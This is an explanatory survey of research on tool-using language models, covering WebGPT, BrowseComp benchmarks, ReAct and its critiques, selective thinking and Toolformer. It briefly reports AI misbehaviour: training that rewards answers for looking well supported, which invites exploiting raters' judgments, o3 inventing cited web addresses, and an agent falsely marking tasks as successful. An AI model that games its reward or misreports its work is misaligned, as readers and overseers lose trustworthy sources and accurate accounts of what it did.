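Nakano and colleagues required WebGPT to cite references mainly so that raters could judge its accuracy, though the references also helped readers. Without a reference, a rater has to research a claim about, say, the chemistry of bread, and two raters may well reach different conclusions. It is much easier to judge whether a quoted passage supports the claim. Raters therefore did no independent research. They marked whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, and rated how trustworthy the references were.

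This procedure rewards answers for looking well supported, which doesn't guarantee that they are true. A model can learn to pick passages that raters will find convincing and ignore other evidence. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted a question's assumptions. They also warned that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so users may check it less.

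### Why looking up can beat remembering

WebGPT's results don't isolate the value of search, because WebGPT, unlike GPT-3, was also trained on human feedback. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) studies the question in a setting simple enough for proofs. Each fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany. One kind of model has to answer from its weights, while the other writes a database query and repeats the returned value in a sentence.

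Their first theorem limits what weights can hold. Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the set of names, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attributes and $\mathcal{V}_a$ the set of possible values for attribute $a$. Suppose a model has $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each, and that for every possible assignment of values to names there is some setting of the weights that answers every question correctly. Then

$$P \geq \frac{|\mathcal{N}|}{b} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \log_2 |\mathcal{V}_a|$$

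We can prove the bound by counting. The weights can take at most $2^{bP}$ different settings. Because each setting gives one fixed set of answers, no two of the $\left(\prod_a |\mathcal{V}_a|\right)^{|\mathcal{N}|}$ possible databases can share a setting. There must therefore be at least as many settings as databases, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

The biographies in Houliston and colleagues' experiments have 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, or about 31 bits per person. Earlier experiments that they cite found that language models store around 2 bits per parameter in practice. At that rate, a million people would need about 16 million parameters. The theorem shows that the number of parameters needed keeps growing as a model memorizes more arbitrary facts, but it hardly shows that today's models are full, because 16 million is a small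 part of a model with billions of parameters. Real facts are also less arbitrary than these. When Houliston and colleagues made relatives share birthplaces, addresses and occupations, models needed fewer parameters because they could store the pattern once.

A related result concerns what happens when memory is short. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) considers a model that must tell true facts from a much larger number of false statements. Let $\alpha$ be the share of true facts that it accepts, $\beta$ the share of false statements that it also accepts, and $R$ the number of bits it can spend per fact. In the limit where true facts are very rare among the candidates,

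$$D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\beta)\big) \leq R$$

The left side, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two acceptance rates are. If the model accepts every true fact ($\alpha = 1$), the left side becomes $\log_2(1/\beta)$ and the bound becomes $\beta \geq 2^{-R}$. With five bits per fact, such a model must accept at least 3% of the false statements. It can lower that share by accepting fewer true facts or by using more memory per fact.

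In their second theorem, Houliston and colleagues prove that a single transformer, the standard design for language models, can answer every question about any database of this form if it can query that database. The transformer needs at most 8 layers and on the order of $|\mathcal{A}|^2$ parameters. The bound doesn't depend on the number of names, so the same model works for a thousand people or a billion.

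The proof constructs the model, which stores a few rules for copying but no facts about anyone. Its first layers identify the attribute from the fixed wording of the question, such as "Where was ... born?" The model then writes the matching start of the query, copies the name from the question, and stops. When the value comes back, the model copies it into the answer.

The proof assumes that questions follow fixed templates, that each template identifies one attribute, that the wording for one attribute never appears in the wording for another, and that questions and answers have a maximum length. The most important assumption is that the database returns the correct value for every well-formed query. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist and does not establish whether training would find them.

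The team trained small models, from about 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, to find the smallest that recalled at least 95% of the facts. Without a database, the required size grew by roughly eight parameters per fact. With a database, it grew at first and then levelled off at about 1,000 facts. Models with a database that were trained on fewer facts than that still memorized them, and on databases they hadn't seen they did worse than a model that gives the same answer to everything. Those trained on more facts learned to write queries, which also worked on new databases.

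The team then trained existing models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50,000 new facts. Memorizing the facts made the models worse at HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and the small models' scores fell the most. Learning to query left HellaSwag scores almost unchanged and took fewer than 20 training steps once the set of facts was large enough. However, each answer takes longer because the model has to write a query and wait for the result.

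### Questions that hide the search term

In these experiments, the question contains the exact name and attribute to look up, but many real questions don't. In 2025 OpenAI released BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that deliberately leave out the obvious search term. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, the question writers started with a fact and worked backwards to a description that makes it hard to find but easy to check.

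One question asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, including one who was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who has a PhD. The answer is a text on the science of bread making. Anyone who has the title can confirm each clue in a few minutes, but no single clue is enough to find it. For example, a search for assistant professors in West Bengal returns many people.

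The writers kept a question only if GPT-4o failed it both with and without browsing. They also ran five Google searches per question to check that the answer wasn't on the first page of results. GPT-4o with browsing was therefore bound to score near zero on the finished test. The result is still informative because the same model with the same tool had done so well on SimpleQA, an earlier test of basic facts, that OpenAI considered it saturated. GPT-4o could look things up when the question made clear what to search for. An early version of deep research had also failed the questions during screening, yet the deep research model that OpenAI later evaluated solved around half of them.

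Deep research uses the same basic actions as WebGPT: searching, clicking and scrolling. It can also read images and PDFs and run Python code, and it takes 5 to 30 minutes per request, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). Its training differs more, because it learned to browse mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Nakano and colleagues had found that this method added little once WebGPT could choose among 64 answers. Another model graded deep research's responses during training against known answers, or against a list of criteria if the task was open-ended. WebGPT's score had come from a prediction of what raters would like, and a model can learn to exploit the errors in such a prediction more easily than it can exploit a known answer.

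Live pages can also be more current than the answers used for grading. OpenAI tested deep research on facts about people and found that the test overstated its error rate because some of the reference answers were out of date. For example, the agent could correctly list more children of a well-known person than the reference answer did.

### The same documents for every agent

BrowseComp scores depend on the model, the search engine and what is on the web that day. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects by replacing the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. It covers 830 of the original questions. People confirmed that the collection contains the evidence needed to answer each question, which averages about six documents. The collection also includes many misleading near-matches.

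The agents search this collection through a retriever, a program that ranks documents by how well they fit a query. BM25, from the 1990s, matches words. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and compares those, so it can match a document that expresses the same idea in other words. Either way, the agent sees the first 512 tokens of the top five documents. The percentages are correct answers:

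| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (32B) | 0.5% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% | 18.4 |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |

Search-R1, an open model trained specifically to use a search engine, answered 3.86% of the questions with BM25, while GPT-5 answered 55.9% with the same retriever and documents. The better retriever raised GPT-5's score to 70.1% and more than doubled GPT-4.1's. All of these models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current agents, but both effects are large enough to justify asking which search engine an agent used to get its score.

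Search-R1 searched fewer than two times per question, while GPT-5 searched more than twenty times. o3 searched slightly more than GPT-5 but scored lower, so more searching doesn't guarantee a better answer. Still, two searches are rarely enough for a question with four or five clues.

Chen and colleagues separately tested each retriever without the loop, using the full question as a single query. The top 100 documents from BM25 included only 4.7% of the evidence. When GPT-5 used BM25 in a loop, it saw at most about 116 documents per question (23 searches with five results each), and these included 61.7% of the evidence. The number of documents was similar, but GPT-5 wrote its own queries and could base each one on the previous results. With the better retriever, the single query found 47.7% of the evidence and the loop found 79%.

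Most of GPT-4.1's failures came from not finding the evidence rather than from misunderstanding it. When Chen and colleagues gave it all the documents with evidence, so that it had nothing to search for, it answered 93.5% of the questions, compared with 35.4% when it searched with the better retriever. Some of the evidence it missed was in documents it had found but seen only the start of. When the researchers added a tool that opens a whole document, GPT-4.1 used it about twice per question and its score rose to 43.6%.

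A fixed collection of text leaves out interactive pages, video and much else on the web. Newer tests fill some of these gaps. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), for example, is multilingual and includes material other than text.

### Do the cited pages support the claims?

An agent that has searched can still answer correctly from memory. GPT-5 answered 26% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without a search tool, and o3 almost 20%, which led Chen and colleagues to suspect that the questions had appeared in the models' training data. To tell whether an answer came from retrieved documents or from memory, a reader needs to know which documents it is based on.

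Chen and colleagues therefore told the agents to cite their sources, and compared the citations with the documents that people had marked as evidence. GPT-5 with the better retriever cited 77% of the evidence it had found. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 cited 72% and gpt-oss-120b cited 56%, although gpt-oss-120b answered more questions correctly than Opus 4. These percentages only measure whether a useful document appears among the citations, so an agent would get full credit for citing the right document next to a claim that the document doesn't support.

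The way the researchers built their collection gives more direct evidence on that point. They gave o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer, and asked it to search the web for text supporting each clue and to list that text with its page address. This should be easier than answering the question, because o3 already had the answer. For 124 of the 1,266 questions, it declined or produced output in the wrong format. The researchers dropped another 137 because at least one cited page failed to download, sometimes because o3 had invented the address.

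That left 1,005 questions. Student annotators read the pages and marked the exact passages that justified each clue. If the pages didn't contain enough evidence, the annotators spent at least 20 minutes looking for better ones. In the end, 830 questions passed. The most common reason for failure was that o3's pages didn't support the clues and the annotators couldn't find enough evidence elsewhere.

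The 17% of questions that failed at this stage is not an error rate for o3's citations, because some failed for other reasons and others passed only after an annotator replaced a bad page. BrowseComp questions are also much harder to document than most questions people ask. But the exercise shows that a neat table of claims, web addresses and supporting text can list pages that don't exist or don't support the claims.

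A harness can easily catch invented web addresses by comparing every cited address with the pages its tools have returned. WebGPT's quote command was stricter and accepted only text that was on the page. Neither check can establish that a passage supports the sentence next to it, or that the page is right. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's false statements on ordinary questions were usually mistakes in paraphrasing or combining its sources, and that wild inventions were much rarer. A reader can catch such mistakes only by opening the page and comparing it with the answer. When OpenAI launched deep research, it acknowledged that the agent sometimes invented facts, had trouble distinguishing authoritative information from rumor, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. Since February 2026, users have been able to restrict its searches to sites they trust, which helps it avoid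 rumors, but they still need to check its paraphrasing against the sources.

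## ReAct and the value of reasoning between actions

WebGPT produced a series of browser commands without writing down any reasons for them. In ReAct, the model also writes short passages of reasoning, called thoughts, between its commands. Yao and colleagues reported in 2022 that this made agents more successful, and researchers have since argued about whether the thoughts were the cause.

### Thoughts as actions

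In an ordinary agent loop, the model picks each action from a set $\mathcal{A}$, such as searching or opening a page. Yao and colleagues enlarge this set to

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible texts. A thought is an action $\hat{a}_t$ from $\mathcal{L}$. The harness runs nothing in response and returns no observation, so the context grows only by the thought itself:

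$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

A thought changes only the context. This can affect the next action, because the model picks that action from $\pi(a_{t+1} \mid c_{t+1})$, and $c_{t+1}$ includes the thought.

For their main experiments, Yao and colleagues did not train a model to do this. They used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and put a few worked examples into its context, a technique called few-shot prompting. People wrote the examples by solving tasks and typing out their thoughts along the way. One example comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. It asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.)

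| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the area that the eastern sector extends into, then its elevation | Search "Colorado orogeny" | An episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
| The passage doesn't mention the eastern sector | Look up "eastern sector" | It extends into the High Plains |
| Find the elevation of the High Plains | Search "High Plains" | The name refers to two different regions |
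| The one in the United States is needed | Search "High Plains (United States)" | They rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| This answers the question | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | |

The search tool returns only the first five sentences of the Wikipedia article whose title exactly matches the query, or a list of similar titles if no article matches. The name "High Plains" does not appear in the question, so nobody could plan the third action in full before seeing the second observation.

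PaLM then worked through new questions in the same format. One was about a US Navy admiral who had collaborated with the author David Chanoff, and PaLM had to name the president under whom he had served as ambassador to the United Kingdom. It searched for Chanoff, then for the admiral, William J. Crowe, and answered Bill Clinton.

### Answering questions with and without search

Yao and colleagues made the prompts for their comparisons by deleting parts of the same examples. Without the thoughts, the model only acts. Without the actions and observations, it only reasons, which is known as chain-of-thought prompting. They also tested sampled reasoning, in which the model reasons through a question 21 times and the most common answer wins. Besides HotpotQA they used FEVER, where the model has to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. The percentages are correct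 answers:

| Prompt for PaLM-540B | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Acting alone | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Sampled reasoning | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| ReAct, then sampled reasoning | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Sampled reasoning, then ReAct | 34.2% | 64.6% |

All of these scores were low even for 2022, when systems trained specifically for the two tests reached 67.5% and 89.5%. The differences between the scores are more informative. Adding thoughts to actions raised the score by about two points on both tests. Adding search to reasoning raised it by 4.6 points on FEVER but lowered it by two points on HotpotQA, where ReAct did worse than a prompt that only asked for the answer. A more capable search tool might have changed that result, since Yao and colleagues deliberately chose a weak one to force the model to reason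 about what to look for.

The best results came from combining ReAct with sampled reasoning. In one version, the harness switched to sampled reasoning if ReAct had not finished within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. In the other, it ran ReAct only if the most common sampled answer appeared in fewer than half of the samples, a sign that the model's parametric knowledge was unreliable on that question.

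To find out why the methods failed, the researchers read 50 wrong answers from each and labeled the cause:

| Cause of failure on HotpotQA | Reasoning alone | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Reasoning error, including getting stuck in a loop | 16% | 47% |
| Search returned nothing useful | not applicable | 23% |
| Right answer, but not in the expected form | 28% | 29% |

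Both methods failed on about 70% of the questions, so the 47% means that ReAct made reasoning errors on roughly a third of all questions, compared with a ninth for reasoning alone. One frequent error was repeating the same thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that the model did this because it always picked the most probable next token.

Despite the 0%, ReAct did sometimes invent things. The researchers read 50 correct answers from each method and found invented facts or reasoning behind 6% of ReAct's and 14% of those from reasoning alone. In one case, the question was which of two board games, San Marco or About Time, came out first. The search for About Time found nothing. The next thought was that About Time is a 2013 film and that San Marco therefore came first, which happened to match the expected answer.

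### Household tasks and shopping

Thoughts made a much larger difference on longer tasks. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent moves around a simulated house to complete tasks such as putting a clean knife on a countertop. A game can have more than 50 locations and take more than 50 steps. Yao and colleagues prompted the model with two examples of the same type of task and tried six combinations of examples. With the best combination for each method, ReAct completed 71% of 134 games, compared with 45% for acting without thoughts. Even with its worst combination, ReAct completed 48%.

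In the knife game, the agent without thoughts picked up the knife but then tried to clean it in the sink while standing at a countertop. The game replied that nothing happened. The agent never went to the sink and repeated the same series of useless commands until the end. After picking up the knife, the ReAct agent wrote that it next had to go to the sink and clean it, and then did so.

WebShop is a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy an item that fits a description. ReAct bought a fully suitable product in 40.0% of 500 tasks, compared with 30.1% for an agent that acted without writing thoughts and 59.6% for human experts. One task was to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips for less than $50. The agent without thoughts bought the first result, a strawberry banana product for $85. The ReAct agent first compared the results with the description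 and picked a better one. Its last thought before buying wrongly named a pack of six as the right option, but it then correctly chose the pack of sixteen, so a thought doesn't always determine the action that follows it.

### What the deletions leave open

Comparing ReAct with reasoning alone isolates the effect of the tool, and comparing it with acting alone isolates the effect of having thoughts in the context. But deleting the thoughts removes several things at once: the useful information they contain (such as the next subgoal), the extra tokens the model generates before it commits to an action, and the placement of those tokens at particular points in the task.

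Yao and colleagues tested the content of the thoughts with a version of the ALFWorld examples in which thoughts only restated the current goal and subgoal. They left out when a subgoal was complete, what came next and where an object was likely to be. Success fell from 71% to 53%. In the knife game, this agent repeatedly wrote that it needed to find a clean knife, but it picked up the dirty one and put it on the countertop without washing it. The researchers also let a person edit two thoughts in a failing game, deleting an invented sentence and adding hints, and the agent then succeeded. This is direct evidence that thoughts can steer actions, though it comes from one game and the hints added human knowledge.

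### The case against the thoughts

A group at Arizona State University reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, kept the ALFWorld setup but changed the examples in the prompt. They moved all the thoughts to the start of each example, replaced them with a placebo ("Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step"), or took the examples from a different type of task. The same researchers added results for acting alone in a later version of the study, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*. It reports these success rates:

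| Model | Acting alone | ReAct | All thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Both examples from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3% | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44% | 50.7% | 61.9% | 41% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% | 36.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 56.6% | 50% | 30% | 6.6% |

GPT-4 did far better without thoughts, the reverse of PaLM's result. All three OpenAI models did better with all the thoughts at the start than with thoughts between actions. Even examples with deliberate mistakes raised GPT-4's success rate to 60%. The only change that badly hurt every model's performance was using examples from another type of task. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were copying the pattern of a similar example and that the thoughts helped little.

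Two further tests support this. GPT-3.5-Instruct completed 52% of tasks that required putting two objects somewhere when its prompt contained examples of the same task, but only 9% when the examples showed putting one object somewhere. Replacing words in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 1.6% but made little difference to GPT-3.5-Instruct's.

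### How far the critique reaches

The critique is convincing about few-shot prompts in ALFWorld. A method that depends on two examples of exactly the right type is fragile, and the GPT-4 result is enough to show that adding thoughts doesn't always help.

Its broader claim, that the thoughts' content hardly matters, doesn't fit the results for Claude 3 Opus. Thoughts raised that model's success rate from 43.3% to 56.6%, while placebo thoughts lowered it to 30%. The GPT-4 and Claude figures come from only 60 games each, so each percentage has a standard error of about six points, but the gap between 56.6% and 30% is too large to dismiss as noise.

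Collecting the thoughts at the start tests whether they have to come between actions, since the agent still has them. ALFWorld suits planning in advance because nothing in the house changes unless the agent changes it, so "Find the object, take it, clean it, put it down" remains a good plan throughout. In the Colorado question, the agent can only plan to look up whatever area it finds in the second observation. Neither version of the study tested question answering, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of reasoning need their own tests.

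Missing commands may also explain the results with mismatched examples. The basic ALFWorld prompt introduces the game in one sentence and then gives the examples, so the model has to learn from the examples which commands exist. An agent that has to heat food after seeing only examples of putting things down has never seen the heating command. Missing commands can't fully explain the results, though, because examples of heating include putting food in the microwave, and they did not help GPT-3.5-Instruct with tasks of putting things down. But agents like the thermostat agent get their commands from tool definitions instead of examples, so the finding about similar examples is weak evidence about them.

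Bhambri and colleagues also added WebShop, where every model and prompt succeeded in 8% of tasks or fewer. They attribute the drop from ReAct's original 40% to examples that no longer resembled the tasks. But acting alone fell just as far below its original 30.1%, so some other difference in the setup may be responsible. It is hard to tell from scores this close to zero whether thoughts help.

### Models trained to think between tool calls

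Yao and colleagues had already found that ReAct's ranking against other methods depended on training. When they only prompted smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of their four basic methods on HotpotQA. After they trained the models on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, it was the best, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the methods.

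Developers now train reasoning models to write out their thinking before they answer or act. MiniMax (2026), a Chinese AI company, says it trains its M2 models on runs in which thinking alternates with actions and observations, whereas older training data put all the reasoning in one block. Such a model doesn't need examples of thoughts in its prompt, so it avoids the weakness that Verma and colleagues found. Experiments on trained models support the claim that thoughts help agents but weaken the idea that each action needs a new one.

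The best evidence on timing comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*. They took successful runs with a thought before every action and checked which thoughts the later actions depended on. For an action $a_j$ with $M$ tokens and a context $h$, they calculated the average log-probability per token:

$$\ell(a_j \mid h) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log P(a_{j,m} \mid h, a_{j,<m})$$

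Let $h_j$ be the context before action $j$ and $h_j'$ the same context with one thought deleted. The deletion makes the action less likely by

$$d_j = \ell(a_j \mid h_j) - \ell(a_j \mid h_j')$$

If $d_j$ stays below a small threshold for the action right after the thought and for every later action, the thought was dispensable. The procedure starts at the second turn, so the opening thought always stays. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on the shortened runs, then continued with reinforcement learning that discouraged dispensable thoughts. They compared it with the same model after standard training:

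| Test | Turns without a new thought | Success, standard training | Success, selective thinking | Reduction in thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 69.7% | 74.6% | 73.3% | 32% |
| WebShop | 55.7% | 52.0% | 53.4% | 80% |
| AppWorld (using apps) | 52.2% | 65.3% | 65.1% | 46% |
| DeepSearch (questions answered by searching) | 5.8% | 35.8% | 35.0% | 62% |

On three of the tests, the agent acted without a new thought on more than half of its turns and did about as well. This agrees with the finding that ALFWorld agents can do their thinking early. On search questions, however, the trained agent still wrote a thought, though a shorter one, on 94% of its turns, as one would expect if each search depends on what the last one found. These results also resemble the original ReAct, in which Yao and colleagues required a thought before every action only for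 questions and let the model choose when to write one in ALFWorld and WebShop.

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tests how much a scratchpad for thoughts helps an agent solve puzzles in which it must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. The agent's harness divides the work among several roles and runs code to check proposed rules. Removing the scratchpad from one role lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.5% to 51.75% and cut the cost by 32%. Chain-of-thought prompting without the harness solved 30%, so most of the improvement came from dividing the work and checking it. As with the original ReAct, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the scratchpad from the benefit of generating more tokens.

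Thoughts also seem to help only if they stay in the context. In *DeepTool* (2026), an agent that kept its earlier thinking did better on all seven tests than one that kept only the tool results and had to work out its earlier conclusions again. This supports OpenAI's instruction that a harness should send gpt-oss its reasoning back after a tool call.

*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) compares two agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, one using a reasoning model and the other a non-reasoning model. Adding the same tools to both raised the reasoning model's success rate and lowered the non-reasoning model's. The non-reasoning model never used the spreadsheet tools, and it wrongly marked tasks as successful in 33% of cases, compared with 22% for the reasoning model. The models also differ in training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

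### When thinking makes an agent worse

More thinking isn't always better. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) turned on the thinking modes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 in simulated physical tasks. Perception and planning improved, but success fell significantly on tasks that need precise movement, such as navigation and alignment. When agents had to pick suitable tools from a large collection in *ToolSearcher* (2026), adding a reasoning step before each search lowered the overall score, and three general-purpose models did no better overall with their thinking modes on.

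The content of a model's reasoning matters as well as its length. *D-CORE* (2026) examines Qwen3-8B on tasks that take several rounds of tool calls. The model kept reconsidering earlier steps at length but rarely broke the task into parts, and this pattern was strongly associated with failure. Giving it a suitable breakdown improved its results. By contrast, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) finds that the strongest agents in its tests thought longer and made fewer tool calls, of which more than 70% succeeded. This is a correlation, and better models may simply need fewer calls.

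Long reasoning can also replace an observation. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes three cases in which an agent did worse with thinking turned on. In the first, it worked through a calculation in its thoughts and gave a confident wrong answer, while the version without thinking ran code and got it right. In the second, it already favored an answer to part of the question and wrote a search query to confirm it, while a neutral query found the correct answer immediately. In the third, the agent had to find a word in an online document, but it reasoned that the document was inaccessible and returned a disclaimer without searching.

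## Toolformer and how models learn when to call a tool

The last of those agents had a search tool but returned a disclaimer instead of using it. Training sets the probability that a model calls a tool at a given point, and researchers at Meta developed an early method for teaching this. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model insert tool calls into ordinary text, kept the calls that made the text easier to predict, and trained the model on the result, so nobody had to label which calls were useful.

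### How Toolformer made its training data

The model was GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and the text came from web pages. There were five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system that was itself a language model with access to documents. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-J reads a few examples of text with calls to one tool, followed by a new text. At every position where it gives a high enough probability to starting a call, it writes several possible calls.
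2. Software runs every call and records the result as text.
3. A filter discards the calls whose results don't help GPT-J predict what comes next.
4. The researchers insert the remaining calls and results into the original texts and fine-tune GPT-J on them.

The filter measures help by the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability. Let $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ be the text, $c$ a call at position $i$ and $r$ its result. If a string $z$ stands in front of the text, the loss from position $i$ onward is

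$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i} \log P(x_j \mid z, x_{<j})$$

The weights $w$ fall from 1/3 for the first token after the call to 1/15 for the fifth, and are zero after that, so a call has to help right where it stands. The filter compares two quantities:

$$L_i^+ = L_i(c, r) \qquad L_i^- = \min\big(L_i(\text{nothing}),\; L_i(c \text{ without } r)\big)$$

It keeps the call if $L_i^- - L_i^+ \geq \tau_f$, where $\tau_f$ is a threshold that the researchers choose for each tool.

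Suppose the text is "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries road traffic". A call placed before "1932" sends the question-answering system the question "When did the bridge open?", and the system returns "1932".

| Token | Weight | Loss with no call | Loss with the call but no result | Loss with call and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 1/3 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| and | 4/15 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
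| carries | 1/5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| road | 2/15 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| traffic | 1/15 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

With natural logarithms, the result raises the probability of "1932" from under 1% to about 61%. $L_i^-$ is the smaller of 2.8 and 2.6, so the call lowers the loss by 1.3 and passes a threshold of 1.0. The question alone lowers the loss a little because it suggests that a date is coming. Comparing with 2.6 instead of 2.8 keeps that small reduction from being counted as a benefit of the tool's result.

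In practice, useful calls mostly scored higher than useless ones. A lookup of the Nile's length, placed just before the text stated the figure, scored 2.08. In a medical text about "85 patients (23%)", a call that divided 85 by 23 scored −0.02. But a search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92, although it returned a useless passage about a song. A calendar call before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" scored only 0.33, although Schick and colleagues judged it useful. Good examples were also scarce for some tools. At a threshold of 1.0, the filter left 60,974 texts with Wikipedia searches but only 994 with calculations.

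### Calling without a loop

Schick and colleagues tested Toolformer on three parts of LAMA, a benchmark of short statements with a missing fact. It completed 33.8%, 11.5% and 53.5% of the statements correctly, beating the best model of the same size without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 percentage points. It also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger.

These gains are better evidence for the value of looking things up than for Toolformer's ability to decide when to do so. The researchers had the software start a call whenever the marker for one was among the ten most likely next tokens, and Toolformer then consulted the question-answering system for 98.1% of the statements. When they required the marker to be the single most likely token, it made calls for 40.3% of the statements in the third part and scored 47.8% there. Under this stricter rule, it got 44.3% right among the statements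 it completed unaided, compared with 34.9% for all statements when calls were switched off. It therefore tended to make calls for the statements it would otherwise have got wrong, but this selectivity disappeared under the looser rule.

Toolformer could make at most one call per input, a limit that kept it from calling tools endlessly without producing an answer. Its training data also contained no examples of one call using the result of another, because GPT-J had written each call independently. Some test questions required looking up today's date and then a fact as of that date, but Toolformer consulted the calendar for only 0.2% of them. It also couldn't reword a failed search, which probably contributed to its score of 48.8% on a set of trivia questions, compared with 65.9% for GPT-3. It had learned to write a call and continue from the result, but not to choose another action based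 on that result.

### Learning from transcripts

A transcript of a whole run shows how one result leads to the next call. WebGPT learned from human transcripts, and Yao and colleagues trained smaller models on successful ReAct runs. A model can also learn from its own runs. Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, described a few tools to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, let it answer questions, and trained it on the runs that ended in a correct answer. This filter is simpler than Toolformer's, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the tool call before it helped.

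The training improved results by 3.7% on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, and had mixed effects on three other question sets. The model could request tools only once per question. When Luo and colleagues gave the untrained model a prompt that allowed several rounds of tool requests, its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 75.8% to 54.8%, so letting a model request tools repeatedly does not by itself make it good at doing so.

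### When a model takes its own action as evidence

Imitating transcripts has a less obvious problem, which *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls self-delusion. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

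Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box opened and $o$ the outcome. When the model only predicts what happens as the expert plays, it correctly gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and predicts a prize with certainty, because opening box 1 always led to a prize in the records. The correct probability is still one half, because a random choice gives no information about where the prize is.

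The error comes from one factor in Bayes' rule. If the model treats its own action like the expert's, its belief after seeing the outcome is

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ counts the action as a clue to what the actor knew. That is right for the expert's actions but wrong for the model's own. The remedy is to treat the model's actions as interventions, written $do(a)$, which removes the factor:

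$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The model then learns from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them.

Ortega and colleagues simulated each rule three times, for twenty rounds per run, with five slot machines. One machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The imitated expert picked the best machine 60% of the time. With the faulty rule, two runs settled on a bad machine, and one of these played the same machine in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. With the corrected rule, all three runs ended mostly on the best machine. These six short runs only illustrate the argument, but the calculation for the two boxes doesn't depend on them.

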